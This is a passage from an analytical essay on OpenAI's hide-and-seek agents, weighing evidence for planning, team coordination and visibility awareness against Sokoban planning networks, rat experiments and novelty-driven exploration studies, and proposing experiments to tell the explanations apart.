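In the experiment where food kept reappearing in new places, the hiders learned to enclose the whole central square after about 15 billion time steps when the square was a sixth as wide as the arena, and after about 45 billion when it was a fifth as wide. When it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food.

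The hiders learned to ignore the food over a whole training run. A person might do the same after working out that the fort would take too much effort, but nothing suggests that any hider weighed the two options during a game. Ignoring the food may not even have been the better choice. Training took three times as long for a slightly larger square, which suggests that hiders rarely complete a large fort by chance. With the largest square, they may never have completed one often enough for training to reinforce it. Baker and colleagues don't report whether the hiders could have built such a fort in the time available.

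Neither experiment can show that an agent responds to a change in its goal, because no agent's goal changed. Each version of the game had its own policy, trained from the start on that version's rewards. Comparing the policies shows what behaviour different rewards produce over billions of time steps. To find out whether a hider builds around the food in order to eat there later, researchers would have to change the food's value for a hider that already does this, then observe what it does before it practises with the new value.

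Psychologists use a devaluation test to check whether an animal is acting out of habit or with an outcome in mind. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by making the rat ill after it eats some away from the lever. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it no longer delivers anything. If the rat presses less from the start, it must be connecting the lever with the food and the food with its new value. If it presses as much as before, it is acting out of habit.

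*The LoCA Regret* (2020) describes a similar test for learning programs, modelled on such experiments in neuroscience. In a simplified version, an agent learns to head for the better of two goals. The researchers then lower the reward at that goal and let the agent gather new experience only near it. The agent passes if it now heads for the other goal when it starts from places it hasn't visited recently. The reasoning, as explained in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), is that an agent that learns with a model of its world can apply new information to places it hasn't been back to.

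A hide-and-seek version of this test could use the hiders from the food experiment. Researchers would train them a little further in a small room with no boxes or seekers, where eating now loses them points, and then return them to the full arena with their weights frozen. If the hiders still built around the food, that would be good evidence that the building was a habit.

If the hiders built elsewhere, the result would be harder to interpret. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) warns that a test of this kind shows whether an agent adapts but provides little evidence of whether it uses a model to do so, because other techniques can also reduce the retraining it needs. The extra training might have taught the hiders to avoid food wherever they see it, which would also keep them from building a fort around it.

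The hiders could also fail the test even if they do plan. A network could compare possible futures at every step and still have a goal fixed in its weights that a short period of retraining doesn't change. Devaluation tests whether behaviour depends on the current value of its outcome, and planning makes that dependence possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Networks that did learn to plan

So far, a learned response can explain everything the hiders do. That doesn't rule out planning, because there is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a planner. PPO is "model-free", meaning that the designers don't give the agent a model for predicting the effects of its actions or a procedure for searching through possible futures. Other model-free methods have produced networks that plan, at least in one puzzle game.

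In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) describes DRC, a network trained at DeepMind to play the game. Its memory is laid out as a grid, like the board, and it runs its layers several times before each move. The best version solved 99 per cent of the ordinary test levels.

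Guez and colleagues judged planning by what an agent does, regardless of its inner workings. They looked for three signs: coping with new situations, learning from relatively little data, and making good use of extra time to think. To test the third, they held trained agents still for up to 10 steps at the start of a level. The DRC agents then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels, although nothing on the board had changed. This improvement is hard to explain if the agents were simply reacting to the board.

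Bush and colleagues thought that other mechanisms might still produce such behaviour, so they looked for plans inside a DRC network. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read particular information from a network's activity. One set of probes predicted, for each square of the board, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Another did the same for the agent's own movements. The smallest probes had 160 parameters, so they were unlikely to be solving the puzzle themselves. They also did far better than similar probes that received only the picture of the board.

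The predictions for the separate squares combined to form connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes changed while the network was running. In one example, the network first represented a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The routes also became more accurate when the agent had extra time before moving.

The researchers then tested whether changing the network's activity would change the agent's behaviour. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same result, where the agent normally took the short one, and added the patterns that their probes associated with the long route. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent took the long route itself in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, and pushed a box along the long route in 56 to 81 per cent. Patterns from untrained probes succeeded in roughly 30 per cent of cases for the agent's route and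 in 4 to 32 per cent for the box's. The routes represented in the network therefore helped cause the agent's behaviour.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, obtained a similar result on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. They also tested several other probes, and found that information a probe can read isn't always information the network uses:

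| What the probe predicts | Quality of prediction (F1 score, maximum 100) | Interventions that changed the action as intended, on average | The same, counting the best of the alternatives tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

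Taufeeque and colleagues also distinguished having a plan from searching for one, which they defined as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their outcomes and picking the best. They found strong evidence that the network had a plan but very little that it searched, and concluded with "low confidence" that it didn't. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires an agent to evaluate its plans, so this left some doubt about whether the network was planning by that definition.

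*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later reduced that doubt by examining the network's weights. The researchers found that parts of the memory, which they call path channels, each represent movement in a particular direction. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and removes its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. Where two routes for a box conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers stopped the 59 path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. Doing the same to only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still cut it by 41.3 per cent.

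I think this counts as planning, because the network represents alternatives and rejects bad ones before acting. It differs somewhat from textbook search, since the network favours shorter routes mainly because they connect first. The network has about 1.3 million parameters, slightly fewer than the hide-and-seek policy, so that policy isn't too small to plan.

### Why the hiders might still differ

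Planning is easier to detect in a Sokoban agent than in a hide-and-seek agent, and probably easier for the agent to learn. A Sokoban player sees the whole board, nothing moves by itself, and every move has a definite result. The DRC network's memory has a place for each square, which makes it easy to mark a route. Hiders face opponents, continuous movement and objects they can't see. The hide-and-seek policy keeps its memory in a plain list of 256 numbers.

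Guez and colleagues also tried networks with plain LSTM memories of this kind. One solved 74 per cent of the ordinary levels, compared with 99 per cent for the DRC. Another did not improve when given extra computing time, so the Sokoban network most like the hiders' lacked one of the main signs of planning. The comparison is rough because the hide-and-seek policy has an attention layer in front of its memory and had far more training. It took 31.7 billion time steps to reach ramp defence, while the Sokoban networks trained for about 1 billion.

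Planning may also depend less on the network's design than this suggests. Bush and colleagues report further evidence of planning in a DRC network that runs only once per move, in a different type of network called a ResNet, and in an agent playing a simplified version of Pac-Man. They still consider it an open question whether "a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment".

Sokoban and hide-and-seek may differ most in how much they reward planning. In Sokoban, a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and the right push often depends on a move many steps later. Hiders can usually recover from a mistake during the preparation phase, because they can unlock their own boxes and move them again. The same few precautions also work in almost every layout. A good set of learned responses would probably earn nearly as much reward as planning, so training would do little to favor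 planning.

The hide-and-seek agents clearly show one of the three signs of planning that Guez and colleagues looked for, since they cope with new arrangements of walls and boxes. They don't show the second, efficient learning, and Baker and colleagues concede that the agents need "an enormous amount of experience". Nobody seems to have tested the third, which is whether the agents do better with extra time to compute before acting.

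### Experiments that would separate the two explanations

No published study seems to have looked for plans inside the OpenAI hide-and-seek policies, and the closest work concerns other agents. *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019) studied a hider in a different game and found signs that its network had learned to register whether the hider itself was visible, which is information about the present rather than the future. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) describes a more relevant method, which trains decoders to predict future events and rewards from the LSTM memory of OpenAI's Dota 2 program.

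Predicting a hider's actions from its memory would not be enough to show that it plans. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) compared several kinds of agents and found that access to the network's internal state moderately improved predictions of an agent's future actions, both for DRC agents and for agents considered not to plan. If a hider's memory helped to predict that it would lock a ramp, the memory might therefore contain a plan to do so, or only a summary of the situation that triggers the response.

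The experiment is feasible because OpenAI released some trained policies along with its code, including one for the quadrant arena, where hiders pull the ramp into the corner room instead of locking it. Researchers could train two probes on the hiders' memory from early in the preparation phase, one to predict where the ramp will end up and the other to predict whether and where a seeker will later climb in. Both should do better than probes that receive only the hiders' observations. The researchers would then alter the memory so that the second probe no longer predicts an attack. If the hiders stopped fetching the ramp but still blocked the doors as usual, this would be strong evidence that they fetch it because they expect an attack.

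Tests of behaviour would be simpler, but removing the seekers to see whether the hiders still secure the ramps would be a flawed test. The program masks any seeker that a hider can't see, so a hider that hasn't yet seen a seeker gets the same information whether there are seekers or not. Even a perfect planner would therefore lock the ramps in either case.

A better version would leave the seekers in full view at first and then close them off in a room without doors, with both ramps outside. The seekers could never reach a ramp, so a hider that plans with a reasonable model of the game would leave the ramps alone. A hider acting on a learned response would probably lock them as usual. The test suggested earlier, with the ramp behind a wall, works the same way. Researchers should run both tests, because a hider might have learned a specific response to one arrangement but is less likely to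 have learned one for each.

Researchers could also use the thinking-time test from Sokoban. The program would hold the hiders still for the first 10 steps, add 10 steps to the preparation phase and start the countdown only when the hiders can move, so they keep the same working time. If the hiders then built better shelters or secured more ramps, their network would probably be using the wait for useful computation. If they did no better, that would fit a learned response, but it wouldn't rule out a planner that needs only one step to choose what to do.

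## Coordination and awareness of the other players

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker and colleagues write that hiders "learn efficient division of labor", often each bringing a box to the building site, and that agents have to coordinate within their team at every stage. This credits the hiders with something like a human player's awareness of teammates, who would leave a box to a teammate already heading for it. A human hider would also think about where the seekers were looking. Baker and colleagues don't claim that their hiders do this, but it's easy to assume because the hiders' reward depends on what the seekers can see.

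Hiders coordinate only if what one does depends on what another is doing, in a way that helps the team. They have a reason to coordinate, because all hiders on a team receive the same reward, and they have the means, because each observes the teammates in its view. But two hiders could finish a task sooner than one even if they ignored each other, so finishing sooner is not enough to show coordination.

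### The extra boxes

In surf defence, teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that larger teams divide the work. They offer no other figures for division of labour, and they give no error bars or number of games for this comparison.

Hiders that ignored each other could produce much the same figures. If a lone hider locks any given box 72 per cent of the time, and each member of a team does the same regardless of the others, two hiders would both miss a box about 8 per cent of the time. Together they would lock 92 per cent of the boxes, 28 per cent more than a lone hider. Three hiders would lock 98 per cent, 36 per cent more than a lone hider.

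The 72 per cent is an assumption, but the true share can't be much higher. A team of three can't lock more than all the boxes, so if it locks 36 per cent more than a lone hider, the lone hider locks at most 74 per cent. If the share is lower, adding hiders that ignored each other would produce larger gains than those reported. The calculation is crude because it treats all boxes as equally easy to reach. If every hider goes for the same easy boxes first, hiders that ignored each other would duplicate more work and gain less, so the reported gains are consistent with some coordination as well as with none.

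Coordination can't be necessary at every stage, because teams of one also went through all six when the arena had walls. Baker and colleagues illustrate box surfing with a game in which a single hider locks both ramps and builds a fort from two boxes and an interior wall.

### Changing the partner

A direct test would compare ordinary teams with teams whose members can't observe each other. The program already masks any teammate outside a hider's view, so researchers could have it always mask all teammates. Hiders often lose sight of each other anyway, so missing this information wouldn't be new to them. If these teams locked as many boxes and closed as many forts as ordinary teams, the hiders would not be using what they observe of each other, though they might still respond to boxes that a teammate moved.

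Researchers could also replace one hider with a partner that stands still. A hider that responds to what its partner does should take over the partner's share of the work, while one that has only learned to do less when another hider is present would leave boxes unlocked. Researchers would have to count locked boxes rather than measure reward, because the team loses a point at every step that the motionless hider is in plain view.

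A third test would pair hiders from different training runs. In the default set-up, a hider's partners are always copies of the same network, so they may have developed habits that work only with each other, such as a rule for who takes the nearer box. OpenAI already had the hiders needed for this test from its three training runs.

Baker and colleagues report none of these comparisons. They did test up to six hiders, but each extra hider is also one more player to keep out of sight, so the reward doesn't measure how well the team shared the work.

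OpenAI also points to a game in the quadrant arena as "evidence of sophisticated coordination". While one hider pulls the ramp into the room, the other drags a box out of a corner and passes it to its teammate. The second hider may have let go of the box so that its teammate could use it. Or it may have let go for some other reason, and the teammate grabbed the box because the grab action always takes the nearest object. One could test this by comparing how often hiders let go of a box at the same spot when a free teammate is near and when no teammate is near.

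### The trap in the corner

The food-protection game, in which hiders walled the seekers in, is better evidence of coordination. Fifty food pellets lie in a central square two-thirds as wide as the walled arena. For each pellet the two seekers collect, they gain 3 points and the hiders lose 3. The three hiders have seven long boxes to build with. The game lasts 200 time steps. The seekers can't move for the first 100 and the hiders can't move for the last 60, so whatever the hiders have built must hold without them.

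After about 70 billion time steps of training, two hiders would push the seekers into a corner while the third followed at a distance. Once the seekers were in the corner, the third hider would quickly grab a box and begin to close the trap, leaving the other two hiders a way out.

All three hiders run the same network, so any difference in their roles has to come from their situations. With only two seekers, one hider has nobody to push. A simple learned response would produce the same division of work. Each hider would push a seeker that no teammate is pushing, and otherwise wait nearby and fetch a box. This would count as coordination because each hider's action depends on what the others are doing, but no hider would need to know that it has a role.

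The hiders' habit of getting out of the trap seems to be a response to the penalty for going too close to the outer walls. A hider shut in the corner would keep losing points after the preparation phase, and when the researchers removed the penalty, one hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers. This doesn't show that the third hider waits for the other two to get out, because they may have learned to leave promptly.

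The rest of the description comes from watching games. Baker and colleagues illustrate one game but don't report how often the third hider hangs back or how often it shuts a teammate in, though both would be easy to count. Freezing the third hider would be more informative than counting. If one of the other hiders then fetched the box, the hiders would be adjusting their roles to what their teammates do.

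### Does a hider register that it is visible?

The policy of OpenAI's hiders takes as input the position and orientation of any seeker in view, which is enough to work out whether that seeker can see them. The hiders may not need to do this, because a closed fort hides them from every direction, and a hider that always builds one can ignore where the seekers are facing. OpenAI didn't test what the hiders represent about a seeker's view.

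*Visual Hide and Seek*, a separate study by four researchers at Columbia University that appeared at about the same time, did test this. Its game has one hider and one seeker in a square arena with obstacles. The hider has no memory and receives only a first-person image with a 120-degree field of view. It earns 0.001 points for each step it survives and loses 1 point when the seeker touches it. The seeker follows a fixed program and doesn't learn. It heads for the hider or the place where it last saw the hider, and otherwise tours a set of points.

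The researchers trained hiders with PPO in seven versions of this game. In some, they changed the hider's speed. In others, the hider gained 0.001 points for each step out of the seeker's sight and lost 0.001 for each step in it, the seeker searched at random, or the obstacles also changed from game to game. They then trained two probes on each network's activity to predict whether the seeker was in the hider's view and whether the hider was in the seeker's. As a control, they also trained probes on untrained networks.

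| Version of the game | Average survival (maximum 1,000 steps) | Games survived to the end | Probe for "seeker in view" (untrained network) | Probe for "hider visible to seeker" (untrained network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 500 | 45% | 91% (77%) | 75% (64%) |
| Faster hider | 526 | 34% | 90% (73%) | 78% (60%) |
| Faster hider, visibility reward | 406 | 33% | 78% (72%) | 63% (60%) |
| Random seeker | 277 | 23% | 96% (78%) | 95% (65%) |
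| Random seeker and obstacles | 291 | 18% | 96% (79%) | 95% (71%) |
| Visibility reward | 236 | 19% | 96% (78%) | 95% (66%) |
| Slower hider | 73 | 1% | 84% (78%) | 81% (69%) |

The hiders in the random-seeker experiment got no reward for staying out of sight, yet a simple probe of their networks could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the seeker could see them. So training a hider only to survive can produce a network that carries information about whether the hider is visible.

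The researchers conclude that a moderate disadvantage makes a hider learn better representations. They base this on a curve relating survival time to probe accuracy, drawn through seven points that each represent a single trained policy. The three hiders with the best results weren't slower than the basic one. They differed from it in how the seeker moved, how the obstacles were placed or what earned reward, and any of these may explain their results better than a disadvantage does.

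The fast hider with the visibility reward learned to approach the seeker from behind and watch it while staying out of its view. Of all seven, this behaviour looks most like keeping track of what the seeker sees. But the probe for that hider's visibility was only 3 percentage points more accurate than the one for an untrained network. The network may have stored the information in a form that a simple probe can't read, or staying behind the seeker may not require that information.

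Even 95 per cent accuracy doesn't show that a hider uses the information, as some of the probes in the Sokoban experiments demonstrated. The accuracy may also reflect something simpler than a grasp of the seeker's point of view. If the front of the seeker is in the picture, the seeker can probably see the hider, so the probe could get most of its accuracy from a network that only recognises the seeker's front.

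### Rats and transparent boxes

In the same month as OpenAI's announcement, Michael Brecht's group in Berlin published a study in *Science* of rats playing hide-and-seek with a human. All six rats learned to seek and five learned to hide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists taught these adorable rats to play hide and seek* (2019). *The Game That Made Rats Jump for Joy* describes how a researcher taught them in small steps, using tickling and play to reward them first for leaving a start box, then for running to another part of the room, and finally for staying in a hiding place.

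The group offered the rats both opaque and transparent boxes to hide in. Brecht called the transparent ones "stupid" hiding places, according to CBS News' *Rats Love To Play Hide And Seek, Scientists Find* (2019). The rats preferred the opaque boxes when hiding. The study's abstract, which *The neurobiology of play* quotes, adds that they did not show this preference when seeking, so a general liking for dark boxes can't explain the choice.

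The tickling can't easily explain the rats' choice of opaque boxes either, since the human tickled a rat after finding it and should have found it sooner in a transparent box. But a hiding rat may head for the dark as it would to escape a predator, without any idea of what the human can see. In the Bernstein Network's *Rats play hide and seek* (2019), Brecht says only that the method "can be used to investigate" whether rats can take another's perspective.

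Brecht was less careful about the rats' brain activity. Some cells in the prefrontal cortex responded when the experimenter closed the start box, the signal that the rat was to seek, and he said this suggested that rats understand the rules. *Unsupervised discovery of behaviorally relevant brain states in rats playing hide-and-seek* (Bagi, Brecht and Sanguinetti-Scheck, 2022) later found that, in the session it examined most closely, the pattern of activity typical of the closed box also appeared at the end of hiding rounds, after the rat had jumped back into the start box. The pattern may therefore reflect being in the box more than being the seeker.

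Bagi and colleagues also studied rats that watched from inside a glass box while another rat played. In 10 of 12 sessions, the watching rat's brain states had no significant relation to what the other rat was doing. This is only weak evidence that rats don't track other players, because the researchers recorded at most 31 neurons at a time and a spectator has less reason than a player to follow the game.

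OpenAI's agents would be easier to test than the rats. In the game, anything that blocks a seeker's view of a hider also blocks the hider's view of the seeker, so a seeker that a hider can see can also see the hider unless it is facing away. Researchers could take recorded moments when a hider can see a seeker, turn the seeker round in the hider's input, change nothing else, and compare the probabilities the policy gives each action. If they stayed the same, the hider would not be using the direction the seeker is facing.

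The researchers could also use the control from the rat experiment and repeat the comparison with the agent's role switched from hider to seeker. This is possible because the same network plays both sides, and its input includes the role for which it will earn reward. If turning an opponent around changed the agent's actions in the same way in both roles, the agent would probably be responding to the opponent's orientation in general rather than to the danger of being seen by a seeker.

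## Directed skill or aimless movement: the comparison with count-based exploration

OpenAI argues that competing against seekers in training taught hiders more useful skills than exploring for its own sake would have. Its blog post contrasts the shelters built by the hide-and-seek agents with the behaviour of agents rewarded for novelty, which "move objects around in a seemingly undirected fashion". The abstract of *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* likewise describes the skills learned through competition as "far more human-relevant".

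The experiment behind these statements shows that a simple novelty reward works poorly in this arena unless someone chooses what counts as new. It is much weaker evidence that the hide-and-seek agents act with a purpose. Simulated robot arms driven by novelty have also since learned enough to flip, throw and stack blocks.

### How the program pays for novelty

Novelty rewards are a form of intrinsic motivation, in which the training program pays an agent for exploring and not for succeeding at a task. Baker and colleagues used the simplest kind, count-based exploration, with the same network design and training settings as in hide-and-seek. The program counts how often each state of the game has occurred and pays more for rare states. Because positions and speeds are continuous, exactly the same state almost never recurs, so the program first has to group similar states together:

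1. It cuts the range of each continuous value, such as a box's position along one wall, into 30 bins.
2. It replaces each bin number with a fixed, randomly chosen code of 16 digits.
3. It strings together the codes that describe each object. Then, across all objects of the same type, it keeps only the largest digit at each place. If one box's code starts 3, 7, 1 and another's starts 5, 2, 1, the pooled code starts 5, 7, 1.
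4. It joins the pooled codes for the different types of object, adds one to the count *N* for the result, and pays the agent 0.1 / √*N*.

Pooling makes the order of the objects irrelevant, so the program doesn't pay an agent for making two boxes trade places.

An agent receives a reward of 0.1 for its first visit to a state, 0.05 for its fourth and 0.01 for its hundredth. It would receive about 1.9 in total for spending 100 steps in one state and 10 for reaching 100 new states.

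How soon new states run out depends on what the program counts. Two values with 30 bins each, such as the position of one box on the floor, give 30² or 900 possible states. At 240 steps per game, an agent could in principle visit all of them in four games. Six values, such as position, rotation and three components of velocity, give 30⁶ or 729 million states, and visiting them all would take more than three million games. An agent that almost never repeats a state receives close to 0.1 at every step, so the reward does little to favor one action over another. Each parallel copy of the game also kept its own counts, so a state that was common in one copy could still bring the full bonus in another.

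These figures are for one box. Three boxes can be arranged in about 122 million ways counting position alone, so it must matter which actions lead to new states, as well as how many states there are.

### How much the agents moved

Baker and colleagues tried three descriptions of the state. The first contained only the positions of the boxes, and the second added their rotation and velocity. They tested both with a single agent. The third contained everything that hide-and-seek agents observe, and they tested it with one to three agents.

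When the description included only positions, the agent consistently interacted with objects and learned to navigate. With the two larger descriptions, the agents moved substantially less, and box movement fell even more sharply. The researchers ran each version with three random seeds and report the results as curves.

The size of the state space probably explains part of this drop, but the agents also had easier ways to earn the bonus. If only box positions count, an agent has to move a box to reach a new state. If rotation and velocity count as well, turning a box on the spot or nudging it at a new speed is enough. With full observations, an agent can earn the bonus without touching a box, by walking about or turning until its range sensors give new readings. Having more agents may also have affected the third result.

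The researchers also tried random network distillation (RND), which doesn't need bins. A network with fixed random weights turns each state into 64 numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers from the states the agents have visited. The reward is the prediction error, which shrinks as the agents visit similar states more often. RND did slightly better than counting with full observations.

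One part of the set-up helped the novelty-driven agents. Baker and colleagues confined the starting positions in these experiments to a quarter of the arena, so that agents would earn extra reward by exploring. Ordinary hide-and-seek scatters agents and objects over the whole arena, and those random layouts would have produced many new states before any agent acted.

The researchers call it a "severe limitation" of count-based exploration that someone has to pick out the interesting dimensions by hand, and add that self-play doesn't need "this degree of supervision". The criticism is fair, but people also chose what mattered in hide-and-seek when they wrote its rules. Writing rules may well be less work than choosing dimensions for every new arena, though the experiment didn't test that.

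The comparison also didn't test the abstract's claim that competition "may scale better with increasing environment complexity". That would have required training both kinds of agent in increasingly complex arenas. Instead, the researchers varied the state description and the number of agents, and only for the novelty-driven agents.

### Aimless to whom?

The movement figures compare the novelty-driven agents only with one another, so they can't show that hide-and-seek agents behave more purposefully. Baker and colleagues also report object movement in hide-and-seek, but those agents started from all over the arena, and the published measure was the largest movement of any box or ramp, whereas for the novelty-driven agents it was net box movement.

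Movement is a poor measure of purpose. The researchers use it as a stand-in for "meaningful interaction", and by that standard the agent that counted box positions did best, though OpenAI describes its movements as seemingly undirected. A hider, by contrast, may need to push a box only a metre to close a doorway, and a good shelter stays put once it is finished.

Even "undirected" is a doubtful description. The position-counting agent earned reward for putting boxes where they had seldom been, so pushing them all over the arena was a good way to earn it. This looks aimless because an arrangement stops earning reward once it becomes familiar, so the target keeps changing. A shelter works equally well in every game, so the hiders' behaviour settles into a pattern that a person can recognise. The researchers could have tested whether the position-counting agent was directed at anything by checking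 whether it moved boxes towards rarely visited places more often than chance would predict.

The judgement that the hiders' skills were more "human-relevant" came from watching the agents, and OpenAI calls this part of the comparison qualitative. In its blog post, OpenAI first describes the behaviour as more "human interpretable" and then predicts that competition will be a more scalable source of "human-relevant skills". Behaviour that is easy to interpret isn't necessarily relevant to humans. People can easily interpret a seeker chasing a hider, but that doesn't make chasing useful to them. Learning to put a box down at any chosen spot might be very useful, even if the agent looked aimless while practising it.

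The setting also affects how the behaviour looks. Three boxes around a hider look like a fort because seekers are searching for it, but the same boxes would look like clutter in the single-agent versions, where there is nobody to hide from. A fairer test would show people only the boxes and walls from both kinds of run, without identifying the agents, and ask which arrangements were made on purpose. The researchers could also have counted how often each kind of agent fully enclosed a space, which needs no human judges.

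If the hiders passed both tests easily, this would show that competition is better than count-based exploration at producing organised arrangements of boxes. It wouldn't show that a hider has an aim in mind, because the tests compare two ways of training agents, not two accounts of what happens inside an agent. Similarly, a thermostat controls a room's temperature much better than a draughty window does, but this isn't evidence that the thermostat wants the room to be warm.

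### Opponents that don't learn

Unlike the novelty-driven agents, the hide-and-seek agents earned reward for a particular result and faced opponents that kept improving. The idea of an autocurriculum depends on that improvement, but the comparison can't show how much it contributed, because the task and the presence of opponents also differed.

A better control would be to train new hiders against seekers that follow a fixed program, like the one in *Visual Hide and Seek*. If these hiders also learned to build forts, a reward for staying out of sight would be enough to explain fort building, and the seekers' learning would matter only for the later stages.

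New seekers could likewise train against frozen hiders from the stage when hiders build forts but don't yet secure the ramps. The original seekers practised against weaker hiders before they met good forts. If the new seekers never learned to use ramps, that would be strong evidence that this gradual sequence matters. If they learned as quickly as the original seekers, the sequence would matter much less than the paper's title suggests.

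Baker and colleagues report no experiments with fixed or scripted opponents. Kamal and colleagues trained hiders and seekers separately, but they rewarded hiders directly for closing doors, so their results can't substitute for such experiments.

Another weakness is that the researchers stopped training the novelty-driven agents once their movement statistics settled. New behavior can still emerge after that point, and in the hide-and-seek runs box surfing appeared only after long training. Novelty-driven agents may be less likely to develop new behavior so late, but comparing both methods after the same number of games would have been more informative.

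### Novelty-driven manipulation since 2019

*Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius, 2022) made it harder to argue that novelty leads only to aimless movement. In the study, a simulated robot arm plays with four blocks without being given a task. The system, CEE-US, trains five networks, called world models, to predict how the robot and the blocks will move after a given action. It rewards the robot for reaching situations in which the networks' predictions disagree, which happens mostly where they have had little training data. The robot uses the networks to look 30 steps ahead and picks actions that should lead to disagreement, so it doesn't have to find these situations by chance.

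The robot began to move single blocks repeatedly after about 16,000 time steps and to pick them up after about 60,000. Free play lasted 600,000 steps, or roughly six and a half hours of simulated time. Sancaktar and colleagues then stopped all training, replaced the novelty reward with a reward for a particular task, and let the robot plan with what it had learned. The table gives its success rates, including in scenes with more or fewer blocks than it had played with:

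| Task | 2 blocks | 3 blocks | 4 blocks | 5 blocks | 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move each block to its own target | 94% | 96% | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| Flip the blocks | 94% | 93% | 88% | 87% | 83% |
| Throw the blocks onto targets out of reach | 67.5% | 67% | 61% | not reported | not reported |
| Stack all the blocks in one tower | 91% | 27% | 2% | not reported | not reported |

Stacking counts as a success only if the whole tower stands, while the other rows give the share of blocks handled correctly. This stricter scoring explains only a little of the drop in success. The robot built a tower of two, which requires placing one block on another, 91 per cent of the time. If it were equally reliable at every level, it would complete a tower of four about 75 per cent of the time, but it did so only 2 per cent of the time.

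Sancaktar and colleagues say that the short planning horizon limits how complex the robot's behaviour can become. In hide-and-seek, locking a ramp may help much more than 30 steps later, so success with blocks doesn't show that a robot of this kind would learn to prepare a shelter.

These results do weaken OpenAI's general argument. Twelve numbers described each block's position, orientation and velocities, which is much the kind of detail that count-based exploration had failed to handle. The researchers didn't have to select the interesting numbers, but they did build in the assumption that the world consists of separate objects that affect one another. In tests with four blocks, a version without this assumption still moved 83 per cent of the blocks to their targets, but it flipped only 25 per cent of them and never built a tower of four.

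Free play gave the robot knowledge it could use for many tasks, but people still supplied the goals. The researchers wrote a reward for each task, and for stacking they added a small incentive to move the gripper towards the next block. Judging free play by whether it looks directed misses most of its value. OpenAI's five "intelligence tests" are therefore a better check, and OpenAI also fine-tuned novelty-driven agents on them.

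The same study helps explain why RND did so poorly in OpenAI's arena. When Sancaktar and colleagues used RND to train an ordinary policy, as OpenAI had, the robot rarely touched the blocks, though it had only 600,000 steps of practice, very little by OpenAI's standards. When they combined RND with a world model and planning, the robot interacted with the blocks far more in the same amount of time. At one stage it held blocks in the air more than it did with CEE-US, yet it became no better at stacking them or moving them to targets, so the amount of movement was again a poor guide to what the robot had learned.

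Part of the group later moved closer to OpenAI's view of novelty. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) argue that general novelty rewards often lead only to simple interactions, because something can be new without being useful for any sensible task. A robot could keep finding new experiences by hitting a desk at different speeds. They used GPT-4, a model trained on human data, to judge what is interesting, and did not add an opponent. They showed it pairs of images from earlier exploration, asked which was more interesting, and trained a reward on its answers. The agent first seeks out situations that score well, such as being near a key, and then tries unfamiliar actions there.

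The researchers tested this system on a simulated desk with a drawer, buttons and blocks, and in a dungeon game where the agent has to fetch a key to open a door or a chest. They report that it interacted with relevant objects more than agents driven by uncertainty alone. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that novelty by itself doesn't favour what people care about. It also shows that competition isn't the only way to steer agents towards "human-relevant" behaviour, although this system learns what is relevant directly from human data.

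The most extensive comparison so far, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues' *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), found mixed results. It tested 24 intrinsic rewards in the same learning system, which trains its policies largely on experience generated by a world model. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm explored a kitchen for a million steps and then had to do several tasks without further practice. RND, which had barely improved on counting in OpenAI's arena, succeeded every time at the microwave task. None of the 24 methods managed to open a hinged cabinet, and only one ever succeeded with the bottom burner, in 20 per cent of attempts. The researchers caution against treating these results as a precise ranking, partly because they ran the methods on different versions of the code.

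They also used Craftax, a game in which an agent gathers materials and crafts tools such as a stone pickaxe. The best method there, Never Give Up, multiplies an RND reward by a second reward for reaching states unlike those seen recently. After 500,000 steps of practice, an agent that had first explored with this method scored 15.8, while an agent that started from nothing scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. But the first agent had already explored for 5 million steps before this practice, so exploring would save steps overall only if the agent could reuse what it learned for at least two such tasks.

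## Transferable skill: the five intelligence tests

If hide-and-seek taught the agents a general skill, such as building enclosures or remembering where things are, they should learn a new task that needs this skill faster than agents trained from scratch. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker and colleagues tested this with five new tasks, called "intelligence tests". The hide-and-seek agent did slightly better than all the agents it was compared with on three tasks, and slightly worse than one of them on each of the other two.

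The researchers also wanted the tests to measure progress, because reward is a poor guide when both sides are learning. OpenAI notes in its blog post that it can be unclear from the reward whether the two teams are improving evenly or have both stopped improving. Rating systems such as Elo, used in chess, can show that a new policy beats an old one, but not whether it learned something new or got better at something it could already do. A fixed task without an opponent avoids the first problem, since a higher score means the agent has become better at the task.

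### How the tests worked

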